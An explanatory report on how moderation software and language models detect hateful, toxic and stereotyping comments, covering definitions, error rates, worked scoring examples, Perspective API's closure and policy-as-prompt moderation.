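# Automated detection of biased and harmful comments, and the risk of reinforcing stereotypes

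## What comment moderation software does

Comment moderation software checks comments on videos, articles and forum posts against a site's rules, and hides, holds or removes those that appear to break them. The rules cover spam, threats and sexual material as well as abuse of social groups. Prejudiced comments are a small part of the work, but they are difficult to judge because the same words can attack a group in one comment and defend it in another.

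Automated moderation is older than the current wave of AI. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, traces it back to spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. In 2017 Facebook still described its use of AI against violent extremist material as "fairly recent". In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of human moderators just as social media use rose sharply, and platforms handed far more of the work to software. EFF urged them at the time to treat the change as temporary, but it has become permanent.

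### One comment, from posting to appeal

When someone posts a comment under a news video, moderation software passes the text to a program that returns one or more scores, usually one for each category of rule-breaking, such as insults, threats or hate speech. Hate speech attacks or degrades people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. A higher score means the program rates a breach as more likely. The site's operator sets a threshold, and the software flags comments that score above it as likely breaches. Readers can also flag comments by reporting them.

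The operator decides what happens to a flagged comment. Besides deletion, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists age barriers, blocks in particular countries, temporary holds, warning labels and quietly ceasing to recommend the comment. According to YouTube's *Learn about comments that aren’t showing or have been removed*, its scanners remove comments that break sitewide rules, while "potentially inappropriate" ones go by default into a review queue for the channel's owner. The "Top comments" view may also leave out comments that look inappropriate, so they stay online but few people read them.

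Channel owners can make the queue stricter, hold every comment, or hold none. YouTube's *Learn about comment settings* says that a held comment stays hidden unless the owner approves it within 60 days. If the owner never opens the queue, holding a comment has the same effect as removing it. The page also says that the AI behind the settings "may not always get it right".

Hartmann and colleagues describe three levels of human involvement. A moderator may decide each case using the score as a guide, or may review only the comments that score close to the threshold. On sites with few resources, the software may act alone.

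Published figures on automated and human moderation are easy to misread because they measure different things. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, as it appeared online in March 2025, attributes the first flag on 99.7% of the comments removed in a single quarter to automated systems. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report by X, formerly Twitter, that 99.75% of its hate-speech removals had required human moderators. Google's figure measures how comments were first detected, not who handled them afterwards, which is what X's figure measures. The two also cover different material, since X's figure is for hate speech and more than four-fifths of the comments that YouTube removes are spam.

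The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services that remove or restrict a user's content to tell the user and cite the law or term of service behind the decision, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The user can then appeal, first to the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they closed over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they feel wronged, and both figures cover far more than comments.

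Software may help with these appeals but may not decide them alone. Article 20(6) of the DSA requires decisions to be made under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff". According to an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024), this wording may allow staff to oversee the process without examining every complaint.

### Who runs these systems

The largest platforms build their own software and pay human reviewers, often through contractors in low-wage countries. News publishers and smaller sites can instead use a ready-made scoring service, such as those from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Hartmann and colleagues name the *New York Times* and Vox Media among the users of Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit is now winding down. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day in 2021.

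Reddit, a site made up of themed communities, relies heavily on volunteers. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Reddit's employees enforce sitewide policy, volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of their own community, and members vote comments up or down, which changes how visible they are. A tool called AutoModerator helps by flagging or deleting posts automatically, but moderators often have to check what it deleted or answer complaints about it.

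Human moderators performed 75.7% of the 36,514 logged actions in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), and about seven in ten of those human actions removed nothing.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest tool is a list of banned words or patterns, and AutoModerator mostly works this way. Because such a filter cannot take context into account, one that blocks a slur removes both comments that use it as abuse and comments that quote it to complain about the abuse. It also lets through any insult made of ordinary words.

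A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. The examples are comments that people called annotators have labelled, for example as acceptable or abusive. During training, the program scores a comment, and an automatic procedure compares the score with the annotator's label and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the score closer to the label. After many such adjustments, the program can score comments that no annotator has read.

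A classifier learns to detect abuse from examples, not from a written definition. It picks up whatever patterns separate the acceptable examples from the abusive ones, and some of those patterns are accidents of how researchers gathered the data. Hartmann and colleagues mention a hate-speech dataset in which a single author had written 90% of the racist tweets, and a single author 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on it could score well in tests by learning one person's phrasing.

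A large language model (LLM) is a general text-producing model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It can judge a comment against rules written in its instructions, without a set of labelled examples for each rule. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub, a tool Reddit has begun to offer its moderators, which uses LLMs to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether suspected breaches are sent to them for review or removed immediately, and they can test a rule on old posts before switching it on. They can change a rule by rewriting a sentence, whereas a classifier might need new labels and another round of training. LLMs have training data too, in their case vast amounts of human writing, and they can pick up the prejudices in it.

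Research has moved in the same direction. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Just over 55% of the studies used transformers, the family of neural networks that includes LLMs.

### False positives and false negatives

All of these tools make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an acceptable comment that the system flags, and a false negative is a rule-breaking comment that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of all acceptable comments that the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of all rule-breaking comments that it misses.

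A service can miss few toxic comments but wrongly flag many acceptable ones, or the reverse. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services. One of their four test sets was Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments written by people. On that set, Google's Natural Language service missed 1.8% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 58.4% of the acceptable ones. Perspective API missed 20.9% and wrongly flagged 3.3%.

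Those test sets held equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. On a real site, most comments break no rule, so even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If 200 of 10,000 comments are abusive, a system with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20% catches 160 of the abusive comments and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable comments, so about three quarters of its flags are mistakes.

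Over-moderation means a high rate of false positives for some kind of speech or group of people, and under-moderation means a high rate of false negatives.

### Why communities automate

The most obvious reason is volume. Google counted 1.25 billion removed comments on YouTube in that quarter, or roughly 160 a second, including suspected spam that channel owners never approved. At ten seconds each, reading only the removed comments would take more than 6,000 people working full time, and billions more comments stayed up. YouTube removed 6.9 million comments as hateful or abusive, about half of one percent of all removals.

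The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects platforms' decisions on every kind of content, including unsafe products in online shops. It held 3.8 billion decisions for a 180-day period in 2026, and platforms made 43% of them without any human involvement.

Speed matters because a comment does harm when people read it. Software can hold an insult before anyone sees it, but if a moderator deletes it the next morning, most of its audience will already have read it.

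Software can also be cheaper than human moderators. Microsoft charged 40 cents per thousand checks at the time of the 2024 audit. Hartmann and colleagues put the lowest pay among outsourced moderators at about $1.80 an hour. At that wage, a person would have to judge about 4,500 comments an hour to match Microsoft's price.

The last reason is that the work harms the people who do it. Park and colleagues cite research linking regular exposure to abusive material with burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. They also tested whether softening the comments would help. Eighty participants played moderators on a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. Some saw the originals, and others saw versions that hid the targeted group, reworded the offensive expressions, or did both and let them click to see the original. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. Those who read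 the softened comments reported no less fatigue and no better mood than the others, even though many of them said in interviews that the tool had felt like a buffer. A single session with stand-in moderators cannot show how months of such work would affect people. Still, the result gives some support to those who want machines to do more of the reading, including Meta (2026), which announced a wider move to AI enforcement.

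Automation does not remove this burden entirely. York and McSherry observe that the people hired to train the models face much the same conditions as moderators, since they have to read the abuse to label it.

### The two complaints

Critics say the software misses attacks on certain groups and also silences speech by or about those groups. CyberWell, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism online, argued in October 2026 that AI moderation needs contextual and linguistic expertise to recognise antisemitic messages. The US advocacy group GLAAD, quoted by York and McSherry, makes both criticisms, saying that poorly supervised systems can "fail to curb harassment and wrongly suppress legitimate LGBTQ content".

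In the second part of the series, EFF cites internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to the documents, software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language material 77% of the time, while Meta's systems missed many instances of hate speech.

The 2024 audit suggests how one system can be both too harsh and too lenient towards the same people. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services often relied on identity terms, words such as "black" that name a social group, to predict hate speech. This reliance raises the scores of harmless comments that mention the group and of counter-speech, which opposes hateful remarks and often quotes them. Similarly, a reclaimed slur raises the score of a comment when members of the group use it among themselves.

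Moderation software can miss an attack that contains none of these words. One statement in the test data tied people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group. This is implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language. The five services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written test set with many examples of implicit hate. The tests ended in August 2024, more than two years ago, so the providers may have changed their models since.

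Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent comments, and raising it does the reverse, so adjusting it cannot fix both problems.

### Biased comments and biased systems

Moderators want the software to find biased comments, which express prejudice against a social group. The software itself is biased if its errors harm some groups more than others, either by protecting them less or by silencing them more.

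A program is biased in this sense if its error rates differ between groups, even if it catches nearly every prejudiced comment. It might, for example, flag gay users' ordinary remarks about their own lives twice as often as similar remarks by other people. A program that misses half of all attacks, whichever group they target, is inaccurate but not biased in this way. Researchers can establish this kind of bias only by comparing error rates across many comments and several groups, and they often leave that step out. In the review that Vergani summarises, only 35.7% of the studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, although those published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies.

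## What counts as a toxic, hateful or biased comment

Researchers can count a system's errors only after deciding which comments it should have flagged, and that depends on whether they are looking for "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" or "biased" comments. Platforms and research papers use these terms loosely, and a comment that plainly fits one definition can fall outside another.

### Toxicity and hate speech

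Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A comment can be toxic without mentioning a social group, for example if it tells a stranger that everything they post is garbage.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, find two faults with this definition. First, it requires both rudeness and driving people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The model therefore learned from labels that do not match the published definition. Second, toxic comments do not always drive people away. The paper cites a 2025 study in which people spent less time on social media once toxic content disappeared from their feeds. If the same remark repels one reader and draws another into the argument, its toxicity depends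 partly on who is reading.

Perspective API will stay online only until December 31, 2026, but its definition of toxicity will remain in use after that. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by their use of the service. Researchers used it to filter LLM training data in 29 of them and to test LLMs in 61. Some researchers also treat its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility, which it was not designed to be. On tweets by members of the US Congress, the score matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every threshold.

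Definitions of hate speech depend on whom a comment attacks and why. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions into 14 elements. Most of the definitions came from research papers, and the rest from platforms, the UN, the EU and two chatbots. The four core elements are a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and a characteristic that the target shares with a group. Without that link, the definition describes only offensive language. Adding "like all Belgians" to the insult "You're an idiot" creates the link.

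Many definitions supply the link with a list of protected groups. Melis and colleagues advise against defining hate speech by such a list, because the groups that count as protected vary with law and culture. The lists also differ between platforms. Meta's *Hateful conduct* covers "direct attacks against people" based on characteristics such as race, caste, religious affiliation or serious disease. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* also protects veterans, who are not on Meta's list. A comment calling veterans parasites could therefore count as hate speech on YouTube but as an ordinary insult on Facebook.

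*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares the definitions that developers write for their own moderation models. Meta's definition for Llama Guard 3 covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics. OpenAI's definition for its moderation model covers text that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate". Google's policy for ShieldGemma names racial slurs and permits positive references to protected groups. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but does not define it. None of these definitions depends on whether readers leave, and none requires rude wording. A calm argument that one race should lose the vote is hate speech. Whether it is also toxic depends on whether "disrespectful" refers only to a comment's tone or also to its ideas.

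### Implicit hate, stereotypes and microaggressions

Implicit hate, which contains no slur or open insult, differs from open hate only in its wording. For example, "Funny how clean the street got once those families moved out" attacks an ethnic group if readers know which families the writer means, but they have to infer the insult. Some of the definitions that Melis and colleagues collected explicitly include this form of hate speech.

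A stereotyping statement presents a widely shared belief about a group as true. The belief may be hostile, neutral or flattering, so "Germans are always on time" is a stereotyping statement but not an attack. Meta and YouTube prohibit only some stereotypes and allow most everyday generalisations. Meta's ban on "harmful stereotypes" covers dehumanising comparisons that have historically been used against a group, and its examples include the claim that Jewish people control the media. YouTube prohibits stereotypes that "incite or promote hatred".

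Researchers who study bias usually use a broader definition. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined twelve datasets: five on stereotypes, three on gender and occupation, and four on hateful or toxic text. They first had to reconcile the labels, because one dataset treated bias against Arabs as racial and another as religious. They also report that models built as safety filters, such as Llama Guard 3, miss subtle bias, which is unsurprising if the filter's definition covers only text that demeans people.

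A microaggression is a small everyday slight that treats someone as inferior or foreign because of their group, often without the speaker meaning harm. If a woman born in Leeds says where she comes from and a classmate asks where she is "really" from, the question contains no claim about any group, but it implies that someone who looks like her cannot be English. Definitions of hate speech that require malice, such as the core definition of Melis and colleagues, exclude such remarks. The same question would be harmless if a hotel guest had jokingly claimed to come from the moon, so a program given only the question cannot tell the two cases apart.

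### Eight test comments

None of these invented comments contains a slur. The verdicts are based on the published definitions, and a particular program might score the comments differently.

| Comment | Toxic? | Hate speech? | Stereotyping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite stereotype: "With respect, women are less capable engineers than men." | Arguable | Yes on YouTube, arguable on Meta | Yes |
| Rude remark about no group: "Nobody asked you. Everything you post is garbage." | Yes | No | No |
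| Quoted insult: "The leaked email says 'migrants are vermin'." | No | No, if it is clearly a report | No |
| Counter-speech: "Calling migrants 'vermin' is vile. They are our neighbours." | Arguable | No | No |
| Joke within a group: "We're Nigerian, so dinner at seven means dinner at nine." | No | No | Yes |
| Account of racism: "The guard followed me round the shop again because I'm Black." | No | No | No |
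| "Positive" stereotype: "Asian students are naturally brilliant at maths." | No | No | Yes |
| Criticism of a religion: "The Catholic Church's teaching on divorce is cruel." | Arguable | No | No |

The remark about women engineers can still count as hateful or toxic even though it is polite. YouTube prohibits claims that a protected group is "less capable". Meta prohibits "unsupported comparisons" of groups by inherent intellectual capacity, but moderators could disagree about whether engineering skill counts as such a capacity. The remark might well make women leave the discussion, which alone would make it toxic under the instructions given to Perspective API's annotators.

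The compliment about maths contains no hostility, so it falls outside the hate speech definitions, but it still assigns an ability to people because of their ethnicity. Majumdar and colleagues count a similar remark, that Arabs are rich, as racial bias. The compliment could also be a microaggression if someone said it to an Asian student who had just failed an exam.

To judge the dinner joke, a reader needs to know who is speaking. Among Nigerian friends it is affectionate, but a landlord who says "They're Nigerian, so the rent will be late" is using much the same stereotype against tenants. Meta makes an exception for speech that people direct at their own group, but only when the intention is clear. The word "we're" is the only evidence that the person telling the joke is Nigerian.

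The account of racism names a group and describes something unpleasant, but none of the definitions covers it, because the prejudice it describes is the guard's. Majumdar and colleagues treat a similar complaint, that people assume every Black person is a criminal, as unbiased.

Meta's policy separates people from "concepts or institutions", so it allows criticism of a religion. "Catholics are cruel" would be an attack on people. The distinction is harder to apply to "We need to get Islam out of this town", which names a religion but could only be carried out against Muslims. Meta restricts attacks on beliefs when they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against believers.

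### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who posts "migrants are vermin" uses the phrase to attack people, while someone who posts "My uncle says migrants are vermin" mentions it, because the words are the uncle's. People often leave out quotation marks online, so readers have to rely on the rest of the sentence to tell the difference.

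Someone who mentions a phrase may also agree with it. The comment about the uncle, for example, could continue "and he's right". A moderator therefore has to judge both whose words these are and what the commenter thinks of them. Meta and YouTube allow people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it, though Meta may remove the comment if the intention is unclear.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether software can make these judgements. They paired hateful statements with replies that human experts had written to oppose them. First they asked language models whether each text used hateful language or mentioned it. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best performer, mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. The researchers then asked several systems whether each text was hate speech, which is the question that matters in moderation.

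| System | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective API, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |

The insult score spares most counter-speech, but it also misses most of the hate. GPT-4 did better on both counts than Perspective's toxicity score.

Across tests on hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Confusing use with mention probably causes some of the wrong flags, although with some replies it may be hard to judge both whether they are mentions and whether they should be flagged.

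Quotation marks did not seem to help GPT-4, which wrongly flagged 29% of the hate-speech replies that contained them and 7% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe. However, the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

Instructions helped much more. The researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. Wrong flags on counter-speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only slightly, from 80% to 77.6%. But experts had written these replies with an obvious purpose, and real comments are often less clear. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people could disguise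 an attack as counter-speech to get past a more lenient system.

A newer test in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses 163 pairs of nearly identical sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters. A program succeeds on a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence is labelled as sexist abuse and the other objects to the same slur. With the slur masked, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of these sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs. It labelled none of the objections as abuse but missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences.

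On the full test, which adds sexist remarks without slurs and harmless comments about women, the best classifier wrongly flagged 32% of the objections and missed 25% of the abusive sentences with slurs. An LLM scored 100%, but the same model had helped write the test, so its score does not show how LLMs would do on unfamiliar comments.

The labels in this test are open to dispute. One sentence labelled as abuse says only that somebody called a girl the slur. That is a mention under the philosophers' definition, because the sentence reports somebody else's words. Since Yadav and Bhardwaj label it misogynistic, their test partly measures whether a program can recognise condemnation. A program trained on such labels could learn to flag neutral reports, such as the comment about the leaked email.

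### Social Bias Frames

A single label such as "hateful" does not record which group a comment demeans or what it implies about them. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, made the fullest attempt to define a biased comment for machines by splitting the judgement into seven questions:

- Could the post offend anyone?
- Did the author mean to offend?
- Does it contain sexual references?
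- Does it target a group, or only an individual?
- Which group does it refer to?
- What does it imply about that group?
- Does the author seem to belong to the group?

Annotators choose from fixed answers to most of these questions, but they name the group and write the implied statement in their own words, usually as a short sentence. One of the paper's examples is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The comment contains no insult, but it makes sense as an objection only if hiring more women would mean accepting weaker candidates. An annotator would enter women as the group and "women are less qualified" as the implied statement. A moderator who sees that entry can check it against the comment and disagree with it, which is harder to do with a score alone.

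The scheme labels offence and intent separately, so it can represent microaggressions as remarks that offend even though their author meant no harm. The dataset has 44,671 posts, including many from offensive joke forums and white-supremacist sites and about 2,000 from a collection of possible microaggressions on Reddit. Three annotators in the US or Canada judged each post, and their answers refer to more than 1,400 groups.

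Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive and 75% of the time on intent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.51 for offensiveness and 0.46 for intent, so by this measure people agree only moderately even when the questions are this specific.

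Two of the test comments fit the scheme badly. Annotators reached the question about groups only if they had marked a post as possibly offensive. If none of them marked the compliment about Asian students that way, the data would contain no record of the stereotype. The scheme also has no question about whether the author endorses or rejects a stereotype, so annotators have to judge this when they decide whether counter-speech is offensive.

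Sap and colleagues then trained two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, to fill in the answers. The models predicted offensiveness fairly well but often produced a stock stereotype about whichever group the post mentioned. In one joke, a Black pupil misses the bin with a paper ball and the teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators identified stereotypes about Black people and basketball, but the model generated "black people are trash", a worse claim than the one in the joke. Today's LLMs are far more capable, but any system that writes out what a comment implies can make this mistake, and a moderator may then read a prejudice that the comment never expressed.

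### One definition or many

Platforms with millions of users have to decide how much of the definition to set centrally. One argument for a shared definition is that people under attack need protection in every forum they visit. Local rules cannot protect them when the community itself is hostile. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)* gives the example of a community devoted to mocking people with physical disabilities. The moderators of such a community are unlikely to enforce a rule against mocking them. Shared rules also make moderation more predictable. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025), a paper on commercial services, cites research showing that people trust moderation more when platforms apply their policies consistently. Common definitions also make research results easier to compare.

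Supporters of local definitions reply that the harm a comment does depends on where it is posted. A joke between friends may be cruel in a support group, yet Perspective API gives the text the same score in both places. People also disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. A single threshold for everyone will therefore suit some readers better than others.

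A universal definition is not neutral either. When Meta rewrote its policy in January 2025, the law professor Kate Klonick told The Intercept (2025) that drawing such lines "was always a political enterprise". Meta's change log shows that the older policy banned both claims that one sex is superior to the other and comparisons of women to household objects. Neither ban appears in the current text, so Meta's edit made many previously forbidden comments acceptable.

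Reddit combines the two approaches by banning the promotion of hate sitewide and letting each community add its own rules. A support group can ban mild rudeness and a comedy forum can tolerate it, but neither may promote hate. This division suits the definitions fairly well, because standards of politeness can vary between forums without much harm, whereas protection from attacks on one's race or religion should not depend on the forum. The division also leaves polite and flattering stereotypes largely to local rules, since the large platforms' hate policies prohibit few of them.

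Local definitions are useful only if the software follows them, and LLMs do so unreliably. Melis and colleagues gave three small LLMs several definitions of hate speech, which were built from the same phrases but included different elements. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced missed hate speech and sometimes reduced wrong flags, but the effect varied with the model and the test set. In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang found that adding definitions changed models' stated reasons more than their decisions. A community that writes its own definition therefore has to test it on its own comments, as Reddit's Rules Hub allows moderators to do.

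## How a system scores a comment

Most moderation software uses one of three designs: a word list, a trained classifier, or a language model that is given a written policy. One of the test comments, "The leaked email says 'migrants are vermin'," shows how they differ. The large platforms' rules allow it because it reports somebody else's insult, but it contains the same three words as a direct attack.

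### Word lists

A word filter converts the comment to lower case and splits it at spaces and punctuation marks, which gives seven words. It then looks up each word in a list of banned terms. The filter flags the comment if "vermin" is on the list and otherwise lets it appear, with no score in between.

A moderator would probably leave "vermin" off the list of banned words, because banning it would also block comments about rats that use the word. The moderator could ban the phrase "migrants are vermin" instead, but the filter would then flag comments that report someone else saying it, as well as comments that use it to attack migrants. It would still miss "migrants are verm1n" and "migrants are pests".

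Some filters also search inside longer words. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from signing up for the internet service because it matched four letters inside the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, 2026). Word lists remain in use because they are fast and cheap to run, and because a moderator can see which entry caused a wrong flag and delete it.

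### Trained classifiers

A classifier first turns the comment into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each number is the count of one vocabulary word in the comment. The vector for the leaked email has a 1 for each of its seven words and a 0 for all other words in the vocabulary.

During training the program has learned a weight for each word. Words that mostly occur in abusive comments tend to get positive weights, and words that mostly occur in acceptable ones tend to get negative weights. The program multiplies each count *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

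z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The total can be any number, so a function called the sigmoid converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the weights are 2.6 for "vermin", 0.9 for "migrants", −0.4 for "email", −0.3 for "leaked", −0.2 for "says" and 0 for "the" and "are", and the constant is −1.8. The comment about the leaked email has a total of 0.8 and a score of 0.69. The bare attack "Migrants are vermin" has a total of 1.7 and a score of 0.85. The words that mark the first comment as a report lower its score, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it.

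Now suppose the comment is a training example that an annotator has labelled acceptable, so the correct score is 0. The standard procedure lowers the weight of every word in the comment in proportion to the error, which is 0.69. With a step size of 0.1, the seven weights and the constant each fall by 0.069, so "the" loses as much weight as "vermin", and the comment's score drops to 0.56. The program can learn which words matter only from the other training comments, where the words appear in different combinations. If most of the training comments that mention migrants are attacks, the weight for "migrants" rises, and harmless comments about migrants score higher too.

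Word counts ignore word order, so modern classifiers use transformers. A transformer gives each word a vector and repeatedly adjusts it based on the other words. The vector for "vermin" can therefore depend on "the leaked email says" earlier in the sentence. The last step is still a weighted sum and a sigmoid.

A classifier can have several final steps. Majumdar and colleagues gave each of their transformers nine, one for each characteristic a comment might target, such as race, religion or age. Each step has its own sigmoid, so a comment that attacks Black women can score high for both race and gender.

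If the categories exclude one another, the program uses a function called softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1:

score for category k = eᶻᵏ / (eᶻ¹ + eᶻ² + … + eᶻᴷ)

With totals of 1 for "acceptable", 0 for "offensive" and 2 for "hateful", the scores are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the best-known classifier for comments. It grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Jigsaw also published sets of labelled comments for other researchers. One contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated by 5,000 crowd-workers. Another contains about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017.

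Perspective was free, replied in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. In their 2026 paper on its closure, Hartmann and colleagues argue that its popularity then led to further use. Once well-known benchmarks relied on its scores, researchers needed them to compare their results with earlier ones.

Their survey shows that researchers used Perspective for much more than work on LLMs. In 83 papers, researchers compared it with other detectors, and in 50 they used it to measure abuse or incivility in online discussions. Another 18 papers were critiques.

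This dependence became a problem because Jigsaw changed the model without numbering its versions or announcing every update. It had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, but the same text could get a different score a year later. Researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether LLMs continue them with toxic language. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models in a widely used toxicity ranking, although the models' text had stayed the same.

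Some researchers used Perspective both to label their training data and to evaluate the finished model. In such a test, copying Perspective's mistakes would raise the model's score.

The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. If 69% of the comments with a score of 0.69 were toxic in that dataset, only about 4% of the comments with that score would be toxic on a site where one comment in fifty is toxic. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

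Yet Perspective detected hate speech in real-world posts better than academic models did, although its results were still poor. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw published unusually detailed information about the system, which made its faults easier to find. The amount of criticism therefore does not show that Perspective was worse than closed competitors.

Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February 2026, and the service ends on December 31. On the Perspective API website, Jigsaw explains that there is "now less demand for a standalone tool" and offers no direct help with moving to another system. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to rerun studies that relied on the live service. To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models.

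The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name.

### Language models that read the rules

An LLM finds the operator's rules in its prompt, the text that it reads before it answers. This arrangement gives *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) its title. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the prompt as an instruction, a policy and the content, joined in that order. For the leaked email, these parts might be:

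- **Instruction:** Decide whether the comment breaks the policy. Answer 1 for yes or 0 for no.
- **Policy:** Do not compare people to animals because of their race, religion or migration status. You may report or criticise such a comparison.
- **Content:** The leaked email says "migrants are vermin".

A capable model should answer 0. If the moderator deletes the second sentence of the policy, the comment breaks the rule as written and the correct answer becomes 1.

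An LLM chooses its next word by giving every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a total, then using softmax to convert the totals into probabilities. The operator can use the probability of "1" as the comment's score before the model writes anything. If the answer "1" has a total of 1 and the answer "0" has a total of 3, and the operator ignores all other words, the comment scores 0.12. The final calculation is the same as a classifier's, but the rule for judging the comment comes from the prompt.

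The operator can also ask for a category and a written reason, or add information about the comment's author. One example prompt in the 2025 paper has slots for the username, profile text, country, number of followers and recent posts. These details might help a model recognise a joke within a group, but using them means the system processes more personal data.

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude can work this way, but their decisions also depend on how the rule is written. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy and tested it on playlist requests from users of a music platform, which moderators had labelled. Decisions were most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. Changing only the punctuation gave an average accuracy of 78.9%, and shortening the text gave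 79.0%, yet these two versions led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. A moderator who tidied up the policy and checked only the overall accuracy would not notice that individual verdicts had changed.

*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem using a distinction from legal theory. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, which leaves the police little to decide, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which requires them to judge each case. Facebook gradually made its hate speech policy more like a set of rules, at least until 2025, but Keydar and colleagues argue that an LLM enforces it more like a standard. The model's behaviour amounts to "rules by the millions", tiny distinctions that nobody wrote down and users cannot look up. The argument rests on legal analysis rather than tests, but the playlist experiment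 gives it some support, because punctuation should not affect how a rule is applied.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a remedy based on precedents. The system stores past cases with their labels, and moderators change the policy by updating those labels. This makes the system less dependent on the exact wording of a prompt, but somebody has to choose the precedents and keep them up to date.

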